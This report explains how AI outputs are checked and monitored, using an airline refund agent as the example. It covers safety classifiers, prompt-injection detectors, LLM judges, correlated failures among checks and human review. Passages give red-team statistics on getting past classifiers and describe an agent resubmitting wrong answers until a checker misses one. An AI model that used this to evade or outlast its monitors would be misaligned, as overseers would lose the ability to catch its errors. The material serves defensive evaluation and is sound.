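### Running generated code

When an agent writes a program, a checker can run it. Suppose the program calculates hotel payments after a storm, and the airline pays for at most two nights. At $120 a night, testers know that one night should give $120 and three nights should give $240. A pass proves that the program gave the expected results for those inputs under the test conditions. It may still calculate the wrong amount for a family with two rooms if no test covers that case. A program could even pass by storing the expected answers and calculating nothing.

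Adding tests catches more errors. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues gave HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, about 80 times as many tests, and many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

Code that gives every expected result can still contain a security hole. *Static analysis* looks for known dangerous patterns without running the code. Meta includes a static analyser called CodeShield in LlamaFirewall, its free collection of checks for AI agents. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report that 96% of the programs CodeShield flagged were insecure, but that it missed 21% of the insecure ones. These are Meta's own results, from 50 hand-labelled programs in each programming language. A first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles around 90% of cases. The rest need a second scan of about 300 milliseconds.

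### Checking a proof

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody chose, a proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a proof assistant, the kind of program Schneider and colleagues used to prove their monitor's algorithm correct. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer states what the code must do and a solver tries to prove that it does.

Nobody has to trust an AI model that writes a proof in Lean, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The proof can still contain gaps or unproved assumptions. Lean can list these, so a reviewer should check the list before relying on the proof.

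A pass from a proof checker proves that the stated property holds under the stated conditions, provided the checker itself works. For example, an airline might prove that its refund program never refunds more than the fare. A program that refuses every refund also has this property, but it is useless to passengers with valid claims.

### Comparing claims with sources

Most of what the agent writes to passengers has no formal property to prove, but a checker can compare it with documents. Suppose the agent writes, "Your flight was cancelled, so we will pay for two hotel nights and refund your $640 fare." The checker splits this into three claims, searches the booking record and the airline's policies for relevant text, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or not found.

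A pass means the checker judged each claim to be supported by the text it retrieved. If the airline has left an old policy online, the claim about hotel nights may match that policy and still be false. The message may also omit the seven-day deadline for sending receipts. It would still pass, because every claim in it is supported, but a passenger who missed the deadline would lose the money.

The labels are a model's judgements, but those judgements are more reliable when the question is narrow. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, describe a study in which a model checked 13,290 separate claims in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them.

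In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking. They found that automated fact-checkers usually don't record which document settled a question, or whether the same claim in different words would have received the same verdict. The systems also lack an agreed criterion for when the evidence is enough to support their explanation. Because of these gaps, users can't tell from the output whether a verdict is right.

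Developers can train a small model to detect unsupported claims. They show it documents paired with claims, each labelled as supported or unsupported by its document, until the model can label new pairs. In 2024 Liyan Tang and colleagues reported that their detector, MiniCheck, performed about as well as GPT-4 at this task for a four-hundredth of the cost. Such a detector makes it affordable to check every message, but it can't detect errors in the document itself.

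### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

A *safety classifier* checks the user's request, the model's answer or both for content that somebody wants to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers train it on labelled examples to score new text, then choose a threshold above which the software blocks the text or sends it for review.

Each threshold gives a classifier one miss rate and one false alarm rate, which together are its *operating point*. A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

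Two detectors can have similar AUROCs but catch very different shares of attacks at a usable false-alarm rate. PromptGuard, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, detects attempts to override a model's instructions, whether they come from the user or from text that an agent reads. On Meta's English test, the first version had an AUROC of 0.987 and the larger model in the second version had 0.98. When Chennabasappa and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger second-version model caught 97.5%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms for real use.

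LlamaFirewall also includes AlignmentCheck, an experimental check in which a larger language model reads the agent's trace and looks for actions that don't serve the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues applied both checks to recorded AgentDojo runs by ten models:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
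| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks, but it wrongly stopped nearly one in ten tasks that the agents would have completed. It is also much slower, because a large model has to read the whole trace. The recorded runs contained only one type of attack.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the classifiers' training examples from a written "constitution" that describes which content to allow and which to block. Developers can therefore cover a new danger by changing the constitution and retraining them.

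In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that using separate classifiers for requests and answers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. It evaluates each answer together with the request, because a sentence that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. It works in two stages to reduce computation. A simple classifier reads activations the model has already calculated and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier made from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two scores.

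Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or five a day at the airline's volume. Some of those requests may have deserved refusal, so the false alarm rate can't be much higher than that. The system used 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed, a far larger saving than if it had used 3.5% of the whole model's computing.

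The new design accounts for little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the drop must have come from other changes, such as better training or different thresholds.

To estimate how many attacks the system misses, Anthropic paid people to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, they found one attack that got detailed answers to most of eight dangerous questions, and none that worked on all eight. The older design had one such weakness per 53,000 attempts, which would amount to between three and four in 198,000. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that older rate, so the result suggests that the new system is better but doesn't establish it.

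All of these figures come from Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tests several developers' safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding them took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

### New subjects and new formats

A classifier can learn quirks of its training data as well as the danger it should detect. If all the attacks in its training set come from one website and all the harmless requests from another, it can score well by recognising each website's style.

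*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the effect with 18 datasets. Classifiers are usually trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest. The researchers also left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on it. The AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100) in the usual test than on the datasets left out. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. The researchers trained these classifiers themselves, so the size of the drop may not apply to commercial products.

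*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of planted instructions separately for changes of subject and changes of format. Its 2,000 examples from medicine, law, finance and programming test whether a detector still works with specialist vocabulary. When the format changed, such as when the text arrived inside a data record, the main problem was more false alarms on harmless text. An airline whose agent reads booking records all day would notice this quickly.

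Harmless requests can also contain suspicious words. A passenger who writes "please ignore my previous message" is probably correcting a mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an independent study of detectors including Meta's PromptGuard family, uses a set of such requests to test for false alarms. It also cites research in which several detectors in commercial use failed on attacks hidden in documents.

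*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on prompts, final answers and the written reasoning in between. It rated them by *F1 score*, which is high only if both the share of flags that are right and the share of unsafe texts caught are high. For final answers, the best classifier scored 86.1% and Meta's Llama Guard 4, which isn't part of LlamaFirewall, scored 62.9%. Most classifiers did worst on the reasoning, and all scored below 15% at pointing to the unsafe words.

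The labels in TRACE came mostly from a majority vote of three other language models, so some may be wrong. Its mix of texts was also unlike normal traffic, since 45% of the answers were unsafe. If 86% of a classifier's flags were right in that mix and it caught 86% of the unsafe answers, it would wrongly flag about 11% of the safe ones. If only 1 answer in 500 were unsafe, about 1.5% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

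### Using a language model as a judge

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge without special training. Engineers give it the output, a list of criteria and perhaps a correct answer for comparison, then ask for a score or a verdict. A judge can assess qualities that a schema cannot check, such as whether a message is clear or leaves out something important.

In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, 13 studies reported how often a model's verdicts matched those of experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. It tended to be higher for narrow questions with explicit criteria than for open-ended ones such as the quality of counselling.

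Some of that agreement is luck. If a judge and an expert both approve most answers, they will often agree even if neither pays attention. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In one study, the model and the experts agreed 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. That implies they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, since (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) is about 0.59.

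A judge's measured reliability also depends on which experts it is compared with. Another judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

A judge is more dependable when a question has a settled answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to questions about legislation, for which official answers existed. It accepted about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right. It was often too strict with correct but vague answers. A judge like this would let few errors through, but its rejection of correct answers would give staff extra work.

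*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving software design, a task with no official answers. At first, the model approved 43% of the suggestions that people had rejected. Adding one sentence asking for caution raised its agreement with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The human experts agreed with one another only moderately more, at 0.72, so part of the problem is that people differ on what counts as good advice.

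*AppellateGen* (2026) used a model to judge predictions of whether an appeal court would change a decision. On a sample of 50 cases, the model's agreement with four legal experts had a kappa of 0.45, which the paper calls "substantial" but researchers usually call moderate.

### Biased judges

A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to quality. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked eight language models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest, did so in 14.7%. Adding harmless filler to an answer also influenced the verdicts, again much more for the small model.

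An airline can guard against the first bias by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time, and sending any disagreement to staff. This doubles the cost. Repeating the question in the same order improves accuracy little, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. On one difficult test, combining five votes from Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

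No judge was best on all four of the study's datasets, so replacing the judge can change a system's score even if the system's outputs stay the same. If the airline switches judges and its pass rate rises from 92% to 95% that month, it should run both judges on the same old outputs before concluding that the agent has improved.

Many people who use LLM judges don't test them for such problems. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 8 of 49 studies tested for specific biases, and only one looked for bias related to race, sex or income. A judge that gives lower scores to messages in imperfect English would treat some passengers unfairly on every request they write, and an overall agreement rate could easily hide this.

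### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that people, or weaker models, can recognise good work they couldn't have done themselves. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating an answer is generally easier than generating one. If he is right, a small trusted checker could supervise a much more capable model.

Some answers are clearly easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, a person may have to try many possibilities, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that Lean can check in minutes. When the right results are known, a programmer can test a program by running it, which takes far less effort than writing it.

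Each of these examples has an exact definition of success, and the output includes everything the checker needs. The researcher John Wentworth argued in the same year that checking is not easier in general. It is easy to write a simple program that never deletes a file, but confirming that someone else's large program never does so may be very hard, because the checker has to rule out every way it could happen.

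The same difficulty affects ordinary text. A checker needs only one document to confirm that the airline pays for hotels, but to confirm that a message omits no important condition, it has to search all the relevant policies, which is most of the work of writing the message.

Advice is even harder to check. Suppose the agent recommends that a passenger take an $800 travel voucher instead of a $640 refund. Whether this is good advice depends on whether the passenger flies again before the voucher expires, and perhaps on whether the airline stays in business. The checker can confirm both amounts immediately, but it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good.

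Even after a year, the airline won't see what would have happened if the passenger had chosen the refund. Measuring long-term effects usually requires comparing many similar cases, and thousands of people may have followed the advice by the time the results arrive.

Open-ended research combines these problems. A reviewer can check a calculation or rerun an analysis fairly quickly, but may need to repeat the whole experiment to discover that the data are wrong. Judging whether the question was worth asking, or whether the researchers overlooked a better explanation, can take as much expertise as doing the research.

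Checking also becomes less reliable when the producer can keep trying. Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong answers, and an agent submits up to ten different wrong answers until one passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The airline can reduce this risk by sending the case to staff after the second or third rejection.

It can also require outputs that are easier to check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues propose that a fact-checking system should supply a "warrant", a separate record of what it has established and on what grounds, which someone else can check. The refund agent could be required to list the status of every leg, the policy clause it applied and its calculation. A program could then check the legs against the booking record and redo the calculation, without judging whether the agent's explanation sounded convincing.

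## How much protection do several imperfect checks give together?

Every check described so far lets some bad outputs through, so an airline would normally use more than one. How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Each check also produces its own false alarms, which somebody has to deal with.

### One check, then two

With 20 harmful refunds in 10,000 requests a day, a check with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3% stops 18, misses 2 and flags about 299 good requests, so under 6% of its flags are real. If h is the base rate of harmful requests, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

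share of flags that are real = h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)

Catching more of the harmful refunds would hardly change the share of flags that are real. Even with no misses, only 20 of 319 flags would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.18%.

Now suppose the system has a second check with the same error rates and stops a refund if either check flags it. If the two checks fail independently, they both miss a harmful refund with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That leaves 0.2 harmful refunds a day, or one every five days.

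But the checks may miss the same refund for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a software vendor's technical guide, describes a simple way to allow for this. Engineers attribute a share β (beta) of each component's failures to causes that affect all the components, and treat the rest as independent. If β is a fifth, each check's 10% miss rate consists of 2% shared misses and 8% of its own. The chance that both miss is then:

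0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 0.0264

This leaves about 0.53 harmful refunds a day, more than two and a half times as many as with independent checks. Adding further checks with the same shared causes helps very little:

| Number of checks | Harmful refunds missed per day, independent | Harmful refunds missed per day, a fifth shared | Good requests flagged per day, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 299 |
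| 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 590 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 872 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 1,410 |

However many checks the airline adds, at least 0.4 harmful refunds a day will get through, because all the checks miss the same 2% of them. False alarms keep increasing with each added check, but more slowly if the checks share some of them, because they then often flag the same good request. With a fifth of false alarms shared, two checks flag 533 good requests instead of 590.

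The airline doesn't know β and can't estimate it by testing each check separately. It could instead run both checks on 1,000 refunds it knows to be harmful. Both checks would miss about 10 of them if their failures were independent, and about 26 if β were a fifth. This test is feasible, although 1,000 harmful refunds is 50 days' worth. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the model to software in digital control systems, where a lack of failure data makes β hard to estimate. For life-critical software, a joint test like the airline's is infeasible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

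### Separately written programs fail together

Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams, and combined by majority vote, would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

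Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such inputs from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

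One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson didn't attribute them to the specification. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately get the same parts wrong.

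*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It tested 69 combinations drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same.

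Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of individual failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so voting would help much less if a developer had already found and removed the bad program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar partial benefit. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement there would have been if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

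### Language models share their mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, both when they answer questions and when they judge each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

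Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader. For the airline, though, it doesn't matter why two models agree on a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts mistakes it would also make. It often overrates models from its own company most. They also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when different companies build them.

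Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

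9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. Panels might do better on clear-cut checks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used questions with set answers, but a vote among 15 models still scored lower than the best single model, at 84.3% against 90.5%.

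The strongest current models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

If the airline's two checks had that correlation, the chance that both miss a harmful refund would be:

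0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

About 1.2 harmful refunds a day would get past both checks, compared with 2 for one check alone and 0.2 for two independent checks. The calculation uses a correlation from a different task, so it is only a guide to the size of the effect.

### What makes two checks different?

Engineers look for *coupling factors*, the similarities that expose several components to the same cause of failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* lists typical ones, including the same design, software, staff, procedures and environment. An airline can go through such a list for each pair of checks.

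Getting the second check from another developer seems to help less than one might hope. Among the strongest judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. Using a different programming language didn't help much either. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, and 81 of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

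Hossain and colleagues did find a low correlation (0.07) between the errors of strong judges and those of small open models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and their extra errors can outweigh the benefit of low correlation. If the airline's second check missed 34% of harmful refunds with that low correlation, about 0.9 a day would get past both checks, fewer than with a second strong check whose errors had a correlation of 0.56. But if it also flagged 34% of good requests, staff would have nearly 3,400 extra flags a day. A mixed panel of eleven judges scored slightly lower than the three strong judges on one of the study's tests (91.5% against 93.3%), although it did best on the other.

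The most useful way for checks to differ is probably in the information they use. Suppose one check compares the refund form with the booking record, and another uses a language model to make the same comparison. If the record wrongly shows that the Lisbon passenger never flew, both will pass the refund. A check against the boarding-pass scans at the gate could catch the error, provided the scans don't reach the airline through the same delayed feed.

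Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in self-driving cars. A separate safety program may check every planned movement, but if it uses the main system's picture of the road, it can't protect a pedestrian missing from that picture. They suggest giving the safety program its own sensors, or at least different software to interpret the sensor data.

Checking by a different method helps for a similar reason. A passenger's sad story might sway a language model, but it can't affect a short program that adds up the fares of the unused legs. The model, however, may detect that the passenger has described a different flight. The studies above compare programs with programs and models with models, so they don't show how much pairing a program with a model would help.

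### The human reviewer is another imperfect check

If the two checks share a fifth of their misses and false alarms, they flag about 553 requests a day, including 19.5 harmful ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 46 hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly six people. The reviewers will see about 27 harmless requests for every harmful one.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Frequent false alarms also teach people to dismiss alerts. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts, though many of those overrides were probably right.

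The opposite problem is trusting the machine too much, known as *automation bias*. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A reviewer who reads the refund agent's confident explanation before looking at the booking could make the same mistake.

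Adding a person doesn't automatically improve on the machine, either. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

Suppose the airline's reviewers approve 20% of the harmful refunds they are shown. They would then let through 3.9 a day, more than seven times the 0.53 that get past both automatic checks. Reviewers see only flagged cases, so they can't stop the harmful refunds that the checks miss. A third automatic check would help very little, while halving the reviewers' miss rate would prevent about two harmful refunds a day.

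It could do this by shortening the queue and having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. It could also slip known harmful cases into the queue, as airport security services do with images of fake weapons. That makes harmful cases less rare and measures how many the reviewers miss.

### Allow, warn, review or block

*Routing* means choosing what happens to each case based on all the check results together, so the airline doesn't have to send every flag to a person. It can allow the refund, allow it with a warning (such as asking the passenger to confirm the details), hold it for review, or block it.

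The best choice depends on the probability q that the request is harmful and on the costs. Suppose a harmful refund costs $400, a review costs $8 and wrongly blocking a good refund costs $40. Reviewers approve 20% of harmful refunds and, for simplicity, never reject good ones. The average cost of each action is then:

- Allow: 400q
- Review: 8 + 0.2 × 400q = 8 + 80q
- Block: 40(1 − q)

Allowing is cheapest when q is below 2.5%, review is cheapest between 2.5% and about 27%, and blocking is cheapest above that. The table applies these thresholds to the two checks, assuming they share a fifth of their misses and false alarms.

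| Result of the two checks | Harmful per day | Good per day | Share harmful | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flags | 0.5 | 9,447 | 0.006% | Allow |
| Only one flags | 2.9 | 468 | 0.6% | Allow, perhaps with a warning |
| Both flag | 16.5 | 66 | 20% | Review |

If the airline had only one check, it should review every flag, because 5.7% of them are real. With two checks, a flag from only one is usually a false alarm. Reviewing everything that either check flags costs about $6,200 a day, including the harm that still gets through, while reviewing only the requests that both flag costs about $3,400. The airline therefore has to choose the two thresholds together, because thresholds that make sense for each check alone can be wasteful for the pair.

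The cheaper policy also lets through 6.8 harmful refunds a day instead of 4.4. An airline that finds this unacceptable has set the cost of a harmful refund too low. If that cost is more than about $1,600, even a single flag is worth reviewing, so large refunds should probably have stricter routing than small ones.

The assumption about shared errors also affects which action is cheapest. If false alarms were independent, only 9 good requests a day would be flagged by both checks, and 64% of double flags would be real. Blocking every request with a double flag would then be cheapest. An airline that wrongly assumed independence would block 66 good refunds a day while expecting to block only 9.

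Most real checks produce scores, so the airline can choose from many pairs of thresholds. It can run both checks on the same labelled requests, calculate the total cost for each pair, and test the chosen pair on fresh requests.

### Layers with a shared blind spot

*Defence in depth* means arranging several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe conditions, and a separate shutdown system stops it if those conditions fail. Engineers rely on the shutdown system for safety because they can examine and test it thoroughly. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare, since they are disruptive and expensive. The argument for this design therefore doesn't rest on multiplying three failure rates.

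The refund agent could be set up in a similar way. The crude last layer would be a fixed limit on how much the agent can pay without staff approval, and the AI-based checks would reduce how often staff have to deal with that limit. The airline could then justify the limit without claiming to know how often the other checks fail together.

The objection to layered checks is that they can make people confident about a danger that none of them covers. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they say we have no feasible way to validate that failures are independent and no strong reason to believe they are. Some situations are hard for every component. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, yet the US regulator, the NRC, reports that when it assesses a fault, an increased potential for common-cause failure is often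 a substantial part of the risk.

Combining several sources can also introduce errors of its own. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser distance sensor) killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept switching between sensors and reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and it never correctly predicted her path.

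Defence in depth is still useful, because even checks that share some misses stop more harmful refunds than one check does. But the airline should also look for harmful refunds that all its checks miss. Its random daily review of 100 requests could find these if staff sampled from unflagged refunds and compared them with information that no other check used, such as the gate scans. Staff would normally find a harmful refund about once every six months, so two in one week would be a good reason to look for a fault that the checks share.

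## Where are these techniques in use, and how mature are they?

Before relying on a set of checks, an airline would want to know whether anyone has used similar checks for years, and how well they worked. Four tests help to judge how mature a technique is:

- **Routine use:** organisations rely on it in ordinary service, not only in trials.
- **Published field performance:** somebody has measured how well it works in service and published the results.
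- **A standard with acceptance criteria:** a written standard or regulation defines what result is good enough.
- **Independent replication:** people who don't build or sell the system have found similar results.

A technique can pass one test of maturity and fail the others. For example, millions of people may use a chatbot whose safeguards nobody outside the company has measured. A standard may require engineers to write certain documents but set no limit on how often the system may fail.

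### Aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried since 2014, has one of the best service records of any runtime safeguard. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no time left to avoid hitting the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot. In one recorded case, it rescued a student pilot who had fainted in a tight turn. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

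The designers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying, so Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act, which keeps false alarms rare.

The number of pilots saved doesn't show how often Auto GCAS fails to save one. The system protects against mistakes by human pilots, not neural networks, but it works the same way whatever caused the dive, so engineers want similar safeguards for learned controllers. ASTM F3269 describes how to build them on the same pattern as Simplex. The standard was first published in 2017 for drones and was extended to other aircraft in 2021. It covers the design, and the certification rules for each aircraft set the permitted failure rate.

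Aviation also has a mature form of confidence scoring in satellite navigation. A receiver approved for instrument flight calculates a *protection level*, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed. If that distance is too large for the current phase of flight, the receiver warns the pilot not to rely on the position. For much of a flight, international standards allow about one undetected dangerous error in 10 million hours. Engineers can justify such a low rate because they understand how satellite clocks, the atmosphere and the receiver cause errors, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of why language models misread requests.

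Even mature checks can cause widespread disruption when they stop a system. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control software received a flight plan in which two places had the same code. The software couldn't process the plan safely, so it shut down, and the backup, which ran the same software, shut down too. No controller received a wrong route, but a review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

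Rules for machine learning in aircraft are much newer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and more autonomous systems. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two and assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. The rules cover flying and air traffic, so they would not apply to an airline's refund agent.

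### Road vehicles

Automatic emergency braking passes all four tests. The software uses a camera or radar to detect a vehicle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. Most new cars in the United States have it. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported in 2017 that cars with emergency braking and a collision warning hit the vehicle in front half as often. A later study that combined data from several manufacturers found a 49% reduction. In 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule with pass marks, such as avoiding contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour.

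Self-driving cars are harder to assure because the software does all the driving. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as camera software failing to recognise a person carrying a large box. Engineers test the dangerous situations they know about and use simulation and road driving to search for others. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data. Neither document sets an acceptable crash rate, so each developer must choose and justify one.

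Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published the structure of its safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). Outsiders can examine the reasoning, but the paper doesn't include all the evidence Waymo uses to approve a release.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found far fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. American companies must report crashes to the regulator, so others can check some of the data.

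This is strong evidence about injuries, but it doesn't show much about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The figures also cover the whole service, so they don't show how much its monitors or confidence scores contribute.

A good average can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases, some after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

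The fallback can cause harm too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a rival company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over as it was designed to do after a collision. It dragged her about 20 feet because it had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

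### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews important changes to a medical device before a company can sell the new version. For AI devices, a company can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan-reading program on images from new scanners and release it only if it passes specified tests. If the change stays within the approved plan, the company doesn't need another review.

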